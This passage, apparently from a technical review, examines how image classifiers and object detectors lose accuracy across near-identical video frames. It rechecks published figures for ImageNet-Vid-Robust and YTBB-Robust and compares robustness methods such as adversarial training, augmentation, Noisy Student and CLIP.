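Not needing labels is also the flip rate's main weakness. A model that classifies the dog as a cat on all 21 frames has a flip rate of zero, as does a program that returns "cat" for every image. A low flip rate therefore means little unless we also know the model's accuracy. Real changes in the scene, such as a cat taking the dog's place, also raise the rate, as does alternating between two correct labels for the same scene.

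On the reviewed sets, comparing each neighbour's prediction with the anchor's is safer than comparing it with the previous frame's, because reviewers judged similarity only to the anchor. A change in scores does not count as a flip if the top class stays the same. Google Research's *robustness_metrics*, a software library for testing classifiers, defines stability more broadly to include the predicted probabilities as well as the prediction itself.

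## How much accuracy is lost, and whether the frames themselves explain it

Between 2019 and 2021, Shankar and colleagues tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers on the two reviewed sets. Each was much less accurate on its worst neighbour frames than on the anchors. Accuracy fell by 14.1 to 20.4 percentage points across 32 networks on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and by 13.2 to 18.6 points across 43 networks on YTBB-Robust.

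The models in the table range from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, to NASNet-Large, whose layout came from an automated search. Each accuracy is followed by its 95% margin of error, and the percentage in brackets is the drop divided by anchor accuracy.

| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: anchor | Worst frame | Drop | YTBB-Robust: anchor | Worst frame | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
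| AlexNet | 49.4 ± 3.0 | 32.0 ± 2.8 | 17.4 (35%) | 45.3 ± 2.2 | 30.5 ± 2.0 | 14.8 (33%) |
| ResNet-18 | 61.9 ± 2.9 | 41.5 ± 2.9 | 20.4 (33%) | 54.4 ± 2.2 | 38.1 ± 2.1 | 16.3 (30%) |
| VGG16 | 61.4 ± 2.9 | 43.1 ± 3.0 | 18.3 (30%) | 55.4 ± 2.2 | 40.1 ± 2.2 | 15.3 (28%) |
| ResNet-50 | 67.5 ± 2.8 | 52.5 ± 3.0 | 15.0 (22%) | 57.0 ± 2.2 | 43.8 ± 2.2 | 13.2 (23%) |
| ResNet-152 | 72.8 ± 2.7 | 57.0 ± 3.0 | 15.8 (22%) | 60.8 ± 2.1 | 46.5 ± 2.2 | 14.3 (24%) |
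| NASNet-Large | 77.6 ± 2.5 | 62.1 ± 2.9 | 15.5 (20%) | 64.9 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 2.2 | 13.5 (21%) |

The YTBB-Robust margins are narrower than those in the study's long results table. The margins in that table are about three points, which fit a test with 1,109 anchors, the size of the other set. YTBB-Robust has 2,030 anchors, and the shorter table in the published version uses the right number.

The drop in accuracy is more certain than either of the two accuracies used to calculate it, because both are measured on the same videos and much of the sampling error cancels out. For ResNet-50, the margin of error on the drop is a little over two points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and about one and a half on YTBB-Robust. Chance cannot explain a drop of 13 or 15 points, but it can easily explain a one-point difference between two networks' drops.

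### Better classifiers lose almost as many points

Anchor accuracy closely predicts worst-frame accuracy. A straight line fitted to the 32 networks on ImageNet-Vid-Robust accounts for 96% of the variation in their worst-frame accuracy. Its slope is 1.07, so a network with ten more points of anchor accuracy typically has about 10.7 more points of worst-frame accuracy, and the drop between the two is only about 0.7 points smaller.

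Years of progress on ImageNet did little to reduce the accuracy drop between similar video frames. Taori and colleagues list ImageNet accuracies of 56.5% for AlexNet and 82.5% for NASNet-Large, a 26-point improvement. The drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust fell from 17.4 points to 15.5 between the same two models.

The results look more encouraging when the loss is measured as a share of anchor accuracy. AlexNet loses about a third and NASNet-Large about a fifth. Gu and colleagues likewise found that more accurate models have higher conditional accuracy. Both descriptions are correct, but neither is enough to judge a new training method. A method that only makes a network more accurate will usually also reduce the share it loses, because the network moves along the line that ordinary networks already follow. To show added robustness, a method has to produce a model that lies above that line.

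Some networks lie a few points off the trend, and comparing the two test sets helps show which of these differences are real. DPN-68b and DPN-131 belong to the same family and have nearly equal anchor accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust (73.7% and 74.0%), yet they lose 19.7 and 14.1 points. On YTBB-Robust they lose 13.8 and 14.1, so the large difference disappears. By contrast, NASNet-Mobile and BN-Inception have the two largest drops on YTBB-Robust and are among the four largest on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, so chance is unlikely to explain their results.

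ResNet-50 loses 1.8 points less on YTBB-Robust than on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but it also classifies fewer of the YTBB anchors correctly to begin with. As a share of anchor accuracy, it loses 22% on one set and 23% on the other, and the shares differ by no more than about three percentage points for any of the six networks in the table. The smaller drops on YTBB-Robust are thus mostly a result of lower starting accuracy, and they give little reason to think that its neighbour frames are easier.

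### The published medians are too low

Shankar and colleagues report that networks trained on ImageNet alone lose a median of 15.0 points of accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 13.2 on YTBB-Robust. Those figures are the drops of a single network, ResNet-50. Only one of the 32 networks tested on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, DPN-131, has a smaller drop, and none of the 43 tested on YTBB-Robust does. The medians recomputed from the full tables are 17.5 and 14.9 points.

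These lists still include three networks, DPN-68b, DPN-92 and DPN-107, that Taori and colleagues classify as trained on more data than the standard ImageNet set. Leaving them out changes the medians only slightly, to 17.4 and 15.1.

The study's headline medians, 16 and 10 points, are for its whole collection of models. The 16 evidently comes from the early version, whose table of 50 results for ImageNet-Vid-Robust has a median of 16.05. The later table has 45 results and a median of 17.0. Both tables include models with special training, which is why their medians are lower than the 17.5 for ordinary networks.

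The figure of 10 points for YTBB-Robust is a larger error. Of the 60 models in the full table, only three lose less than 11 points, and the median loss is just under 15. The 10 may come from the main text's short table of representative models, whose median is close to 10, but that table has only six entries for YTBB-Robust, and three of those models were specially trained to improve accuracy on these tasks or resistance to attacks. If 10 is taken as the normal loss, an ordinary network will seem unusually weak, even though nearly all the others share the same weakness.

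ResNet-50's small drop also makes it a hard baseline to beat. The YTBB table includes another ResNet-50, apparently the plain version trained for comparison with noise-trained models, which loses 15.1 points, compared with 13.2 for the first. Two models with the same architecture can therefore differ by about two points, as much as some robustness methods are supposed to gain.

### Detectors lose track of objects as well as their names

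Object detectors have the same problem. They are scored by mAP, the mean average precision over all classes. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with the box a person drew. Researchers measure the overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together.

Shankar and colleagues tested three detectors on ImageNet-Vid-Robust rather than YouTube-BoundingBoxes, which has boxes for only one frame per second, too few for this test. Two of the detectors are versions of Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. The researchers also scored all three on localisation alone, where a detector must draw a box around the object but need not name it.

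| Detector | Task | Anchor mAP | Worst-frame mAP | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Detection | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Localisation | 76.6 | 64.2 | 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Detection | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Localisation | 77.8 | 66.3 | 11.5 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | Detection | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | Localisation | 80.9 | 70.3 | 10.6 |

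The headline median of 14 points for detection is correct. R-FCN was trained on different data and tested on fewer videos, so its scores are not comparable with those of the other two models.

The drop is 1.0 to 5.1 points smaller for all three detectors when only localisation is scored, although Shankar and colleagues write that switching to localisation does not improve it. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, for example, loses 16% of its localisation score and 22% of its detection score. Some of the loss must therefore come from wrong labels, as when a detector labels a fox correctly in the anchor frame but labels it a sheep in a neighbouring frame. Most of the loss remains when labels are ignored. In other examples from the study, the box around an airplane or a motorcycle is in the wrong place.

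Errors in where the box is drawn matter for a car or a robot, which can often avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. They also show that similar classes with nearly equal scores are not the only cause of flicker, since a detector that only confused "fox" with "sheep" would still draw the right box.

### Dissimilar or mislabelled frames

All these results depend on the neighbour frames being fair test images. If many of them showed something different from the anchor frame or had the wrong label, flaws in the test sets would explain the drop in accuracy. To measure the effect of human review, Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-152 on video frames and scored it both on all the frames they had collected and on only those that passed review.

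| Test set | Frames | Anchor accuracy | Worst-frame accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Before review | 80.3 | 64.1 | 16.2 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | After review | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 |
| YTBB-Robust | Before review | 88.1 | 78.1 | 10.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | After review | 92.9 | 84.7 | 8.2 |

The published table lists accuracy drops after review of 14.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 8.9 on YTBB-Robust, but subtracting the table's own accuracies gives 14.6 and 8.2. By that calculation, review reduced the drop by 1.6 points on the first set, about a tenth of the original drop, and by 1.8 points on the second, almost a fifth. The paper's figures for these reductions are 1.8 and 1.1 points.

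Shankar and colleagues conclude that the remaining changes in prediction come from a lack of robustness. This is reasonable but needs more support than this comparison provides, because a few bad frames can greatly lower worst-frame accuracy. ResNet-50's drop of 15.0 points corresponds to about 166 of the 1,109 sets. If reviewers had wrongly accepted one misleading neighbour in each of those sets, these frames could in principle cause the whole drop, while making up less than 1% of the 21,070 accepted pairs. One reviewer was enough to accept a pair in the first round, so an error rate of that size is conceivable.

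CLIP, a much stronger model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, provides a better check. It loses only 6.1 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 6.7 on YTBB-Robust. If a neighbouring frame no longer showed the object or had a wrong label, CLIP would normally get it wrong too. Such frames can therefore explain a loss in roughly 7% of the sets at most, which is less than half of ResNet-50's loss on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and about half of its loss on YTBB-Robust. The true share is probably lower, since CLIP must also get some clear, correctly labelled frames wrong.

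CLIP's result is consistent with some neighbours being slightly harder than the anchor but still clear enough for a good classifier. Such frames do exist, because errors are more frequent farther from the anchor. Shankar and colleagues found that review reduced errors at every distance, mostly in the frames farthest from the anchor, where the picture has had the most time to change. Errors still increased with distance after review, so either classifiers are affected by small changes that people accepted as insignificant, or the reviewers missed some larger changes.

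### Video compression

Another possible cause is the way video files store frames. An i-frame is stored without reference to other frames. A p-frame reuses content from earlier frames, and a b-frame reuses content from both earlier and later ones. Some frames are therefore of lower quality than others even when the scene hardly changes, and those frames could be the ones that determine a worst-frame score.

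To test this, Shankar and colleagues removed one type at a time from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and scored the fine-tuned ResNet-152 on what was left.

| Frames tested | Anchor accuracy | Worst-frame accuracy | Drop | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 | 1,109 |
| Without i-frames | 84.7 | 70.3 | 14.4 | 1,104 |
| Without p-frames | 83.9 | 73.7 | 10.2 | 415 |
| Without b-frames | 85.4 | 73.2 | 12.2 | 699 |

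Removing p-frames cut the drop by 4.4 points, or 30%, more than the effect of human review. Taken at face value, the table suggests that compression matters a good deal, although the paper describes the differences as modest and concludes that compression is not a significant cause.

A simpler reason for the smaller drops is that these tests probably had fewer neighbours per anchor, which gave a network fewer chances to fail. The filters for i-frames, p-frames and b-frames removed 5, 694 and 410 anchors respectively. These add up to the full set of 1,109, so each filter removed the anchors of one type. Because the anchors are a random sample, the neighbours should have about the same mix of types, with less than 1% i-frames, 63% p-frames and 37% b-frames. If the filters also removed neighbours of the same type, as a test "without p-frames" implies, an average set of 19 neighbours shrank to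 about seven without p-frames and 12 without b-frames.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that whenever the network fails on a set, it gets two of the 19 neighbours wrong. Seven neighbours picked at random would include at least one of those two errors 61% of the time, and 12 would do so 88% of the time. Even if compression had no effect, the drop of 14.6 points would shrink to about 9.0 without p-frames and 12.8 without b-frames. The measured drops are 10.2 points without p-frames and 12.2 without b-frames.

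The close match does not prove that compression is harmless. Real errors come in runs of varying length, frame types follow regular patterns, and some videos may have no b-frames. The sets left after each filter may also come from different kinds of video. Separating the two explanations would require deleting the same number of neighbours at random and checking whether the accuracy drop shrinks by the same amount. Shankar and colleagues report neither that comparison nor the number of neighbours left.

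Removing i-frames reveals little about the effect of compression, because it removed only five anchors and left nearly every set intact. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images still loses 15.6 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which is somewhat better evidence against compression as the main cause. But JPEG compresses each picture separately, so this training did not include the errors that can spread to p-frames and b-frames from neighbouring frames.

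### Frame rate, broad classes and hard classes

The ten-frame window covers more time at low frame rates, so videos with unusual rates could inflate the average drop. Shankar and colleagues scored the fine-tuned ResNet-152 separately on the three most common rates.

| Frames per second | Videos | Anchor accuracy | Worst-frame accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 292 | 87.3 | 73.3 | 14.0 |
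| 29 | 383 | 87.7 | 74.9 | 12.8 |
| 30 | 313 | 78.3 | 61.7 | 16.6 |

Unusual frame rates are not the cause, because accuracy drops by 14.4 points on these 988 videos combined, almost the same as the 14.6 for the whole set. The drop on the remaining 121 videos must be about 17 points, but they are too few to affect the average much.

The table can't show whether a longer window makes classifiers fail more often, because the three frame rates are too similar. The largest and smallest drops occur at 30 and 29 frames per second, where the windows are nearly the same length. Something else about the videos must explain that difference. The network is also nine points less accurate on the anchors of the 30-frames-per-second videos.

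The conversion from narrow ImageNet classes to broad ones might also explain some of the drop, because it puts networks that divide their score among many breeds at a disadvantage. Shankar and colleagues removed the conversion by training a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet photographs labelled with the 30 broad classes. It scored 61.0% on the anchors and 44.9% on the worst frames, a drop of 16.1 points (the paper prints 15.1). After fine-tuning on video frames, the same network scored 77.8% and 59.9%, a drop of 17.9 points.

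Both drops are at least as large as the ordinary ResNet-50's, so the conversion does not cause the loss. The network trained on broad labels was also less accurate on the anchors. Shankar and colleagues suspect that a network learns less from broad labels because it never has to learn to tell a husky from a malamute.

For the fine-tuned ResNet-152 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the typical class loses about as much accuracy as the whole set, so a few difficult classes do not seem to dominate the average. The median drop across the 30 classes is 14.0 points, compared with 14.6 overall, although lions and monkeys are particularly hard in the worst frames. On YTBB-Robust, the median class loses 6.7 points, compared with 8.2 overall. This suggests that the losses there are somewhat more concentrated, but the class figures on that set are less reliable because some classes are very small.

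### Frames that are hard for every model

Worst-frame accuracy uses whichever neighbouring frame each model handles worst, so that frame can differ between models. One network may misclassify the third frame after the anchor and another the eighth frame before it. The drop in accuracy could come mainly from such individual errors, or from a smaller number of frames that almost every network gets wrong.

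To separate these possibilities, Shankar and colleagues chose one neighbour for each anchor, the one that the most models misclassified, and tested every model on that frame instead of on about 20 neighbours. Accuracy still fell substantially on both test sets, but by less than when each model was scored on its own worst frame.

Part of the drop is therefore common to many models. If networks erred on unrelated frames, even the neighbour with the most errors would be only slightly harder than a random one, and a random neighbour is on average no harder than the anchor. Whatever makes these frames difficult, whether a turned head, slight blur or a compression fault, affects many designs in the same way. The rest of the drop appears only when the worst frame is chosen separately for each network, so a single set of difficult frames cannot explain all of it.

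The size of the shared part of the accuracy loss is uncertain because the same models were used to choose the frames and then tested on them. Their particular weaknesses influenced which frames were chosen, much as those of one ResNet-50 influenced which images went into ImageNet-A, so a model outside the collection might lose less accuracy. A fairer test would use half of the models to choose the frames and test the other half on them.

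The controls rule out unusual frame rates and the conversion to broad classes as the source of the drop. They also rule out a few hard classes as the main source on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Bad labels and dissimilar frames can explain only part of the drop, and the same is true of frames that are hard for every model. The controls don't settle whether compression contributes, because the compression control changed both the frame type and the number of neighbours. The controls for review, compression, frame rate and hard classes all used one fine-tuned ResNet-152, and those for compression and frame rate covered only ImageNet-Vid-Robust, so their exact percentages may not hold for other networks or videos.

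## Robustness interventions compared with ordinary models of equal accuracy

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, an adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 gets at least one neighbour wrong in 59% of the frame sets, compared with 43% for an ordinary ResNeXt-101. Its accuracy drops by 13.5 points between the anchors and its worst frames, while the ordinary network's drops by 16.1. Judged by the drop alone, the adversarially trained network looks more robust, partly because it classifies only 54.3% of the anchors correctly, compared with 73.3% for the ordinary network, and so has fewer correct classifications that could become errors.

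Worst-frame accuracy has the opposite problem, because anything that makes a model more accurate tends to raise it, even if the model flickers as much as any other with the same accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore judge a robustness intervention (a change to training or architecture meant to make a model more robust) by comparing the changed model both with ordinary models of equal accuracy and with the same model before the change.

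### The accuracy trend and the distance from it

Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of a model f on the original images and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted ones. For the consistency shift, these are anchor accuracy and worst-frame accuracy. Taori and colleagues plot the two against each other for standard models, meaning those trained only on the usual ImageNet training set, with no robustness intervention. They fit a line through these points, called the accuracy trend, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy it predicts for a model with original accuracy x.

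They fit the line on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. The scale stretches the region near 100%, so that moving from 98% to 99% counts for far more than moving from 50% to 51%. This makes sense because the first step removes half of a model's remaining errors and the second only a fiftieth. The trend is a straight line between the two logits:

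logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b

Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the best straight-line fits. The method gives a = 0.98 and b = −0.74 for the 32 ordinary networks that Shankar and colleagues tested on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. With a so close to 1, a network's odds of getting every neighbour right are a little under half its odds of getting the anchor right. For example, an anchor accuracy of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) corresponds to a worst-frame accuracy of 58.5% (odds of about 1.4 to 1).

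| Anchor accuracy | Worst-frame accuracy on the trend | Expected drop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.4% | 17.6 |
| 60% | 41.6% | 18.4 |
| 70% | 52.4% | 17.6 |
| 80% | 65.1% | 14.9 |
| 90% | 80.6% | 9.4 |
| 95% | 89.6% | 5.4 |

By this standard, a model that drops from 90% to 81% is thus no more robust than one that drops from 60% to 42%. The last three rows are less certain than the first three because they extend the line beyond the networks used to fit it, which had anchor accuracies from 49% to 78%.

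Effective robustness is a model's distance above the trend:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Relative robustness is the change in accuracy under the shift when an intervention turns model f into f′:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Neither effective robustness nor relative robustness is enough by itself. A program that answers "dog" for every image almost never loses a correct answer between neighbouring frames. If a tenth of the anchors show dogs, it scores about 10% on both the anchors and the worst frames. The trend, extended down to that accuracy, predicts about 5% on the worst frames, so the program has an effective robustness of around 5 points despite being useless. Relative robustness, meanwhile, can come from any gain in ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues say that a useful intervention should make both measures positive.

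Substituting one definition into the other shows how they are connected:

τ(f′) = [ β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f)) ] + [ ρ(f′) − ρ(f) ]

The first bracket is the part of the change due to the model's new ordinary accuracy, and the second is the change in effective robustness. For the two ResNeXt-101 networks, the line above gives −20.2 points for the first bracket and +3.8 for the second, a total of −16.4. The comparison is a little rough because the adversarially trained network also has extra layers that remove noise from its internal signals, but the loss from lower ordinary accuracy is about five times the gain in effective robustness.

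### The 204-model testbed

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models, most of them already public, under 213 test conditions. This produced about a billion predictions and made the study roughly 100 times larger than earlier ones. The study divides the models into three groups.

| Group | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88 | AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet |
| Robustness intervention | 86 | Adversarial training, training on altered images, anti-aliased networks |
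| More training data | 30 | Models trained on up to a billion Instagram images |

The study's main text gives the number of standard models as 78, which would make the total for the three groups only 194. The full list in the appendix has 88, for a total of 204.

The testbed uses video frames in two tests. The first compares a model's performance on ImageNet photographs with its performance on anchor frames, to measure how well it performs on video footage in general. The second, the consistency shift, compares anchor frames with their worst neighbour frames, to measure flicker. An intervention can improve performance on footage without reducing flicker, and some of the results below make sense only if the two tests are considered separately.

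On the consistency shift, most interventions left models close to the trend, but there were exceptions. Adversarial training makes models more consistent than their accuracy predicts. Training on some kinds of noise raised worst-frame accuracy on YTBB-Robust, and one model trained on extra data combined high accuracy with effective robustness on both video sets. However, Taori and colleagues found no model with both large effective robustness and large relative robustness, and gains on one video set often failed to appear on the other.

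### Adversarial training makes models steadier but less accurate

Adversarial training helps with changes between neighbouring video frames, in the limited sense that it improves effective robustness. There was little reason to expect this, because most pairs of neighbouring frames differ by far more than the changes used in such training.

| Average for adversarially trained models | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
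|---|---|---|
| Effective robustness, all designs | +6.7 | +4.9 |
| Effective robustness, ResNet-50 only | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| Relative robustness, ResNet-50 only | −8.5 | −0.7 |

The last row shows why these models don't fix flicker. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 is steadier than an ordinary model of equal accuracy, but adversarial training also makes it much less accurate. Taori and colleagues list an ImageNet accuracy of 76.1% for the plain ResNet-50 and between 47.9% and 62.4% for four adversarially trained versions. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in consistency, so an adversarially trained network would typically get 8.5% more frame sets wrong than the plain one.

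On YTBB-Robust the two effects nearly cancel out. Some adversarially trained ResNet-50s beat the plain one, and the average difference of −0.7 points depends on which plain network is the baseline. Shankar and colleagues tested two plain networks, with worst-frame accuracies of 43.8% and 42.9%, and the average difference would be slightly positive against the second. These results predate the 2021 correction to the testbed's YTBB-Robust scores, so individual figures may be off.

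The choice of baseline also matters on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The plain ResNet-50 lies about 3 points above the line fitted to the 32 ordinary networks, while ResNet-34 lies 2 points below it and ResNet-101 half a point below. Since the networks most similar to ResNet-50 show no such advantage, its position is probably due partly to chance. If ResNet-50 lay exactly on the line, the average relative robustness would be between −5 and −6 points instead of −8.5, which is still a clear loss.

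Shankar and colleagues chose the ResNeXt-101 at the start of this section because it was then the best model at resisting attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value. Their table gives its drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust as 12.4 points, but its accuracies, 54.3% and 40.8%, differ by 13.5. They call the benefit of its adversarial training modest, about 3 points compared with models of similar anchor accuracy. Measured against the logit line, it is 4.6 points. On YTBB-Robust, an ordinary network, VGG13, is a closer match in anchor accuracy. VGG13 falls from 54.2% to 37.7%, and the adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 falls from 53.6% to 43.2%. The share of sets in which all the neighbours are classified correctly is therefore 5.5 points higher for the ResNeXt-101.

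Adversarial training is a more likely cause of the difference than network size or design. The ordinary models of equal accuracy are small or old designs such as VGG13 and AlexNet, so a ResNeXt-101 might be steadier because it is larger and more modern. But among ordinary networks, anchor accuracy alone predicts worst-frame accuracy so closely that design appears to have little further effect. The ordinary ResNeXt-101 whose drop is 16.1 points lies less than a point above the logit line. Only a test of a ResNeXt-101 weakened in some other way, for instance by training it on fewer images, could confirm that adversarial training is the cause.

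### Training on noise, blur and other altered images

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its training images so that it learns to give the same answer despite the alteration. If video compression or camera noise causes flicker, training on compressed or noisy photographs should reduce it. Shankar and colleagues tested this with several ResNet-50s, each trained on one kind of alteration. The table shows their results on YTBB-Robust alongside those of what appears to be the plain ResNet-50 trained for comparison.

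| Alteration in training | Anchor accuracy | Worst-frame accuracy | Drop | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 42.9 | 15.1 | |
| Shot noise | 61.3 | 46.4 | 14.9 | +3.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 60.2 | 45.7 | 14.5 | +2.8 |
| JPEG compression | 62.3 | 45.7 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Impulse noise | 60.6 | 45.5 | 15.1 | +2.6 |
| Brightness | 58.9 | 42.6 | 16.3 | −0.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 57.5 | 41.8 | 15.7 | −1.1 |
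| Defocus blur | 48.4 | 29.1 | 19.3 | −13.8 |

Four of the altered training sets raised worst-frame accuracy by about three points, although the drops in the first five rows hardly suggest an improvement. The gain came from higher accuracy in general. A line through the 43 ordinary networks tested on YTBB-Robust predicts worst-frame accuracies of 46.3% for the network trained on shot noise, 45.1% for Gaussian noise and 45.5% for impulse noise, all within a point of the measured values. The JPEG-trained network was almost two points below the line.

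This still helps users, because the network classifies every frame correctly in more of the sets, but it is close to a null result on flicker. The gain also did not carry over to ImageNet-Vid-Robust, where the networks trained on the three kinds of noise had worst-frame accuracies between 50.2% and 51.1%, below the plain ResNet-50's 52.5%. Across all seven networks tested there, the drops in accuracy ranged from 15.0 points, for the plain ResNet-50, to 18.7.

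Shankar and colleagues report a median drop for noise-trained models of 15.6 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 16.6 on YTBB-Robust. Both figures are the drops for the JPEG-trained network. That network is the median of the seven noise-trained models on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but the median on YTBB-Robust is 15.7 points, so the reported figure overstates the median drop there by about a point.

Taori and colleagues traced the extra accuracy to the shift from ImageNet photographs to video frames. When they treated the ImageNet photographs as the original images and the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust as the shifted ones, several augmentations had positive effective and relative robustness.

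| Alteration in training | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | +5.4 | +6.3 |
| Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression together | +4.8 | +5.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| Pixelation | +5.4 | +2.0 |
| Greyscale | +6.9 | +1.8 |

These networks are better at recognising objects in YouTube footage than their ImageNet accuracy predicts. That may be because YouTube frames are often noisy and heavily compressed. Taori and colleagues leave the cause open, though, and greyscale training does not fit that explanation well. A network that recognises more of the anchors also tends to recognise more of their neighbours, so these networks have higher accuracy on both, with about the usual drop between them.

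A network trained on images with altered colour saturation shows even more clearly that robustness to an artificial change may not carry over to video frames. When Taori and colleagues changed the saturation of test photographs, this network lost only 1 point of accuracy, while an ordinary network lost 12. Between video frames, the saturation-trained network lost 18 points and the ordinary one lost 19.

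### Regularisation on twelve networks

Gu and colleagues tried a different kind of remedy on the 12 network designs they had trained on YouTube frames. Most of their techniques are forms of regularisation, which restrains a network during training so that it does not fit its training images too closely:

- Weight decay pulls the network's weights towards zero.
- Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the right class.
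- Clean logit squeezing penalises large raw scores, the values a network computes before it converts them to probabilities.
- Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the raw scores of two unaltered images.
- Sigmoid outputs give each class its own yes-or-no score, so that the classes no longer compete for a total of 1.
- Adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training, penalises differences between the raw scores of an image and an attacked copy of it.

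No technique improved conditional accuracy for all 12 designs, though 25 settings were tested for each technique. The reported gains are 0.8 points for MobileNet-V1 with adversarial logit pairing, 1.2 for ResNet-152 with weight decay, and, for VGG19, 1.0 with clean logit pairing and 1.3 with clean logit squeezing.

Six techniques on 12 designs make 72 combinations, so a few gains of about a point could easily be luck. Choosing among 25 settings makes lucky gains even more likely. Small changes in ordinary accuracy could also explain the gains. All the retrained models stayed within 1.2% of their original accuracy, but a change of that size could raise conditional accuracy by around a point, since the two rise together. A technique that helps only one design would still be useful to someone who runs that design, but to find out whether the 1.3-point gain for VGG19 is real, somebody would have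 to train the network several times with and without logit squeezing and compare the averages.

Because these trials limited changes in accuracy, they also complement the adversarially trained models in the testbed, which lost a great deal of accuracy and gained several points of effective robustness. Gu and colleagues used a form of adversarial training that kept accuracy almost unchanged, and found almost no benefit. The two results are not directly comparable, because Gu and colleagues used a more lenient score than worst-frame accuracy and had no human review of their frames. But both fit the idea that gaining consistency through adversarial training requires losing accuracy.

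### Noisy Student: extra data and a much larger network

Among the testbed's 30 models with extra training data, Taori and colleagues single out EfficientNet-L2, trained with a method called Noisy Student, for combining high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on the consistency shift. In this method, a teacher network labels unlabeled images, here 300 million from a collection internal to Google. A student network then learns from these labels and from ImageNet, while random noise and image alterations make its task harder. The resulting model had an ImageNet accuracy of 88.3%, the highest in the testbed, and an effective robustness of 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

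The first figure is barely larger than the margin of error of about two points on one network's drop on that set. The second is too large to be sampling error, but it comes from the set whose scores needed correcting. Both figures also rely on the upper end of the trend, where there are few standard models.

If the effect is real, the amount of data cannot fully explain it. The testbed includes a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images and several networks trained on a billion images from Instagram, and none of them showed the same effect. EfficientNet-L2 differs from them in its size, self-generated labels and noisy training. Taori and colleagues point to self-training as a promising explanation because other researchers had found that it also helps against attacks. With only one model of this kind, the contributions of size, labels and noise cannot be separated.

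### How much of CLIP's small drop comes from its accuracy

CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, has the best results on both video sets. Shankar and colleagues tested its largest version without further training (zero-shot). In this setting, CLIP compares an image with a short text for each class and picks the class whose text matches best. Its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 89.2% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 95.2% to 88.5% on YTBB-Robust. They conclude that CLIP is significantly more robust than every other model they tested, although a model that starts at 95% should have a small drop in any case.

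For example, a line through just two networks gives an estimate of CLIP's worst-frame accuracy. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the plain ResNet-50 has an anchor accuracy of 67.5% and a worst-frame accuracy of 52.5%, while the ResNet-152 fine-tuned on video has 84.8% and 70.2%. On the logit scale, these pairs are (0.73, 0.10) and (1.72, 0.86), so the line's slope is (0.86 − 0.10) / (1.72 − 0.73), or 0.77. CLIP's anchor accuracy has a logit of 3.01, where the line gives 0.86 + 0.77 × (3.01 − 1.72), or about 1.85. This converts to a worst-frame accuracy of 86.4%.

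CLIP scores 2.8 points higher than the line predicts. For a model with CLIP's accuracy, the line predicts a drop of 8.9 points, compared with actual drops of 6.1 for CLIP and 14.6 for the fine-tuned ResNet-152. CLIP's higher accuracy therefore accounts for about two thirds of its advantage over the ResNet-152. On YTBB-Robust, the same method predicts 88.8%, slightly more than the 88.5% CLIP achieved.

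Two networks are too few to define a trend, and one of them was trained on video, so this is only an illustration. The line through all 32 ordinary networks is better founded. It predicts 90.2% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, one point above CLIP's score and within its margin of error, which would leave CLIP with no effective robustness. But this prediction requires extrapolating the line from 78%, the highest anchor accuracy among those networks, to 95%.

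The choice of scale matters a great deal when the line is extended this far. A straight line through the same 32 networks on the ordinary percentage scale predicts a worst-frame accuracy of only about 80% for CLIP, which gives CLIP an effective robustness of 9 points. There is good reason to distrust this line near the top, however, because it also predicts that a model with every anchor right would fail on 15% of the frame sets. Since the anchors are a random sample of frames, a model that gets all of them right should get nearly all of their neighbours right too. The true trend must therefore bend upwards somewhere, as the logit line does.

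CLIP is the clearest improvement for anyone who needs correct answers in every frame. Its worst-frame accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust is 19 points higher than the fine-tuned ResNet-152's. It is unknown whether CLIP's predictions flicker less than those of an ordinary model with 95% accuracy would, because nobody has published scores for an ordinary model that accurate on these frames.

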